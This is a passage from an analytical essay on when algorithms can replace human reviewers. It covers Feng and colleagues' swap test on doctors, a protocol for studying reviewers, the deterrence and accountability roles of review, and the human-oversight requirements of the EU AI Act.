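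The algorithm produces a risk score, and each cut-off gives a different true positive rate and false positive rate. Feng and colleagues replace a doctor if, with at least 95 per cent probability, a single cut-off beats the doctor on both rates. They replaced 269 doctors, or 46.1 per cent, under this rule. On separate cases, the algorithm and the remaining doctors together identified 33 per cent of abnormal births, compared with 23 per cent for the doctors alone. The false positive rate fell from about 21 to 19 per cent.

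The researchers then reversed the burden of proof and replaced every doctor who had not clearly outperformed the algorithm. Only six or seven doctors kept their role, depending on the exact rule. For more than 300 doctors, the data did not settle whether they were better or worse than the algorithm, so the outcome depended on the starting assumption. Under the original rule, doctors with more cases were more likely to be replaced, apparently because more data made it easier to prove that they were worse. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less suitable when people make few decisions or when some action is rarely appropriate, as in the search for rare harms.

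Comparing error rates also does not show whether a reviewer adds information. Suppose that 100 of 200 cases are harmful. A model catches 80 of them and raises 10 false alarms, while a reviewer catches 40 and raises 12. Feng and colleagues' rule would favour replacing the reviewer, given enough data. But suppose the reviewer's 40 include 15 of the 20 that the model missed, and 9 of the reviewer's 12 false alarms are on cases the model cleared. Flagging every case that either one flags would catch 95 harmful cases, with 19 false alarms. If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the company should keep the reviewer.

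As with the college advisers, a correct warning could count as a false positive if the couple sought treatment that prevented an abnormal birth.

Feng and colleagues also point out that pooling people makes them look worse. Suppose an algorithm's true positive rate is always the square root of its false positive rate, and two doctors are exactly as good as the algorithm but differ in how cautious they are. One catches 20 per cent of risky cases with a false positive rate of 4 per cent, and the other catches 80 per cent with a false positive rate of 64 per cent. On average they catch 50 per cent with a false positive rate of 34 per cent. The algorithm would catch 58 per cent at that false positive rate, so the average makes the doctors look worse than the algorithm although each of them matches it.

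### A protocol for a convincing study

A company that wanted strong evidence for cutting human review could proceed as follows:

1. Before collecting any data, write down the smallest gain worth paying for, the cost of each kind of error, the rule for combining judgements and the grounds for excluding a case. Choose the sample size by the number of harmful cases it is likely to contain.
2. Record each reviewer's judgement before the reviewer sees the model's answer, because people who see the answer first tend to copy its errors. Ask for a probability as well as a verdict, since two cases with the same verdict may still have different probabilities. If reviewers normally see the model's answer, record a further judgement afterwards to measure how the usual arrangement performs.
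3. Have someone else determine the outcomes without seeing either judgement, preferably from better evidence than the reviewer and the model had. Where a warning would normally lead to a fix, test an unfixed copy of the system in isolation.
4. State the exact version of the model, its instructions, its tools and its cut-off. Keep its scores as well as its verdicts, so that the reviewer gets no credit for information already in the score. Match cases closely, because poor matches can cause false rejections.
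5. Remove any reward for agreeing with the model or pleasing a client. A reviewer who knows something can always hide it.
6. Report results for each reviewer and each type of case, including the number of harmful cases in each group. Twenty reviewers and five types of case make 100 groups, so some will look good or bad by luck, and most will be too small to support a negative conclusion.
7. Repeat the study whenever the model changes, using new cases as well as the old ones, because users and attackers change what they do.

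The last step becomes impossible if the company stops all human review, because it will have no new human judgements to compare with the next model's. It could keep reviewing a random sample, but if 1 in 1,000 of its 100,000 annual cases is harmful, a 5 per cent sample would contain only about five harmful cases a year. The company would have to add planted cases or keep a larger share of its reviewers.

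### What review does besides predict

Even conclusive evidence that reviewers add no information would address only one function of review. *Auditing for Human Expertise* cautions against treating its test as a recommendation to automate, because there are often moral reasons to prefer human decision-makers.

One such function is deterrence. Developers who expect an inspection may take more care, which leaves the inspector with fewer faults to find. The inspector will then have few informative pairs, even though faults would become more common if the inspections stopped. A company could measure the deterrent effect by telling a random half of its teams that a person will review their work and comparing how many faults each half produces. The argument for a human inspector is weaker if an AI inspector would deter developers equally well, or if developers learn that the inspector never notices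 anything.

Review can also make someone answerable for a decision. A patient or a rejected job applicant may want an explanation from a person who had the authority to decide otherwise, and a court may need to know who was responsible. A reviewer can do this without predicting better than the model. But it is unfair to hold reviewers responsible for errors they had no realistic chance of noticing.

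The power to stop a system is separate from the ability to detect that something is wrong. An operator who shuts down a system because a monitoring model raised an alarm adds no information to the alarm, but the shutdown may still prevent harm. If the monitor misses the problem, an operator who relies on it entirely will miss it too.

EU law will require human oversight of some systems whatever the result of a statistical test. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

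These requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by certain other EU laws (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*).

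Article 14 does not require the overseer to predict better than the system, so a failed swap test would not by itself put a company in breach or release it from the duty to provide human oversight. The test could still help show whether the oversight is effective. If reviewers never catch anything the system misses, the company may need to give them more time, training or information.

The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. An analyst could test whether the second person adds anything by comparing matches on which the system gave the same score and the first person gave the same verdict. If both people make the same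 mistakes, the second confirmation offers little protection.

The strongest objection to keeping reviewers who add no information is that they can make a system more dangerous. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that these policies give officials and the public a "false sense of security". An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will check it, then avoid responsibility when that person fails to prevent the harm. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter similarly complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

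Suppose a reviewer catches 10 per cent of an algorithm's harmful decisions, but the agency uses the algorithm for twice as many decisions because it has been promised that they will be reviewed. If the new decisions are as risky as the old ones, total harm rises by 80 per cent (2 × 0.9 = 1.8). A study of the reviewer's judgements would find a small benefit because it would not count the harm from wider use. An agency that keeps a reviewer to sign decisions or operate a stop button should therefore judge whether the algorithm is safe enough as if nobody were checking its individual decisions.
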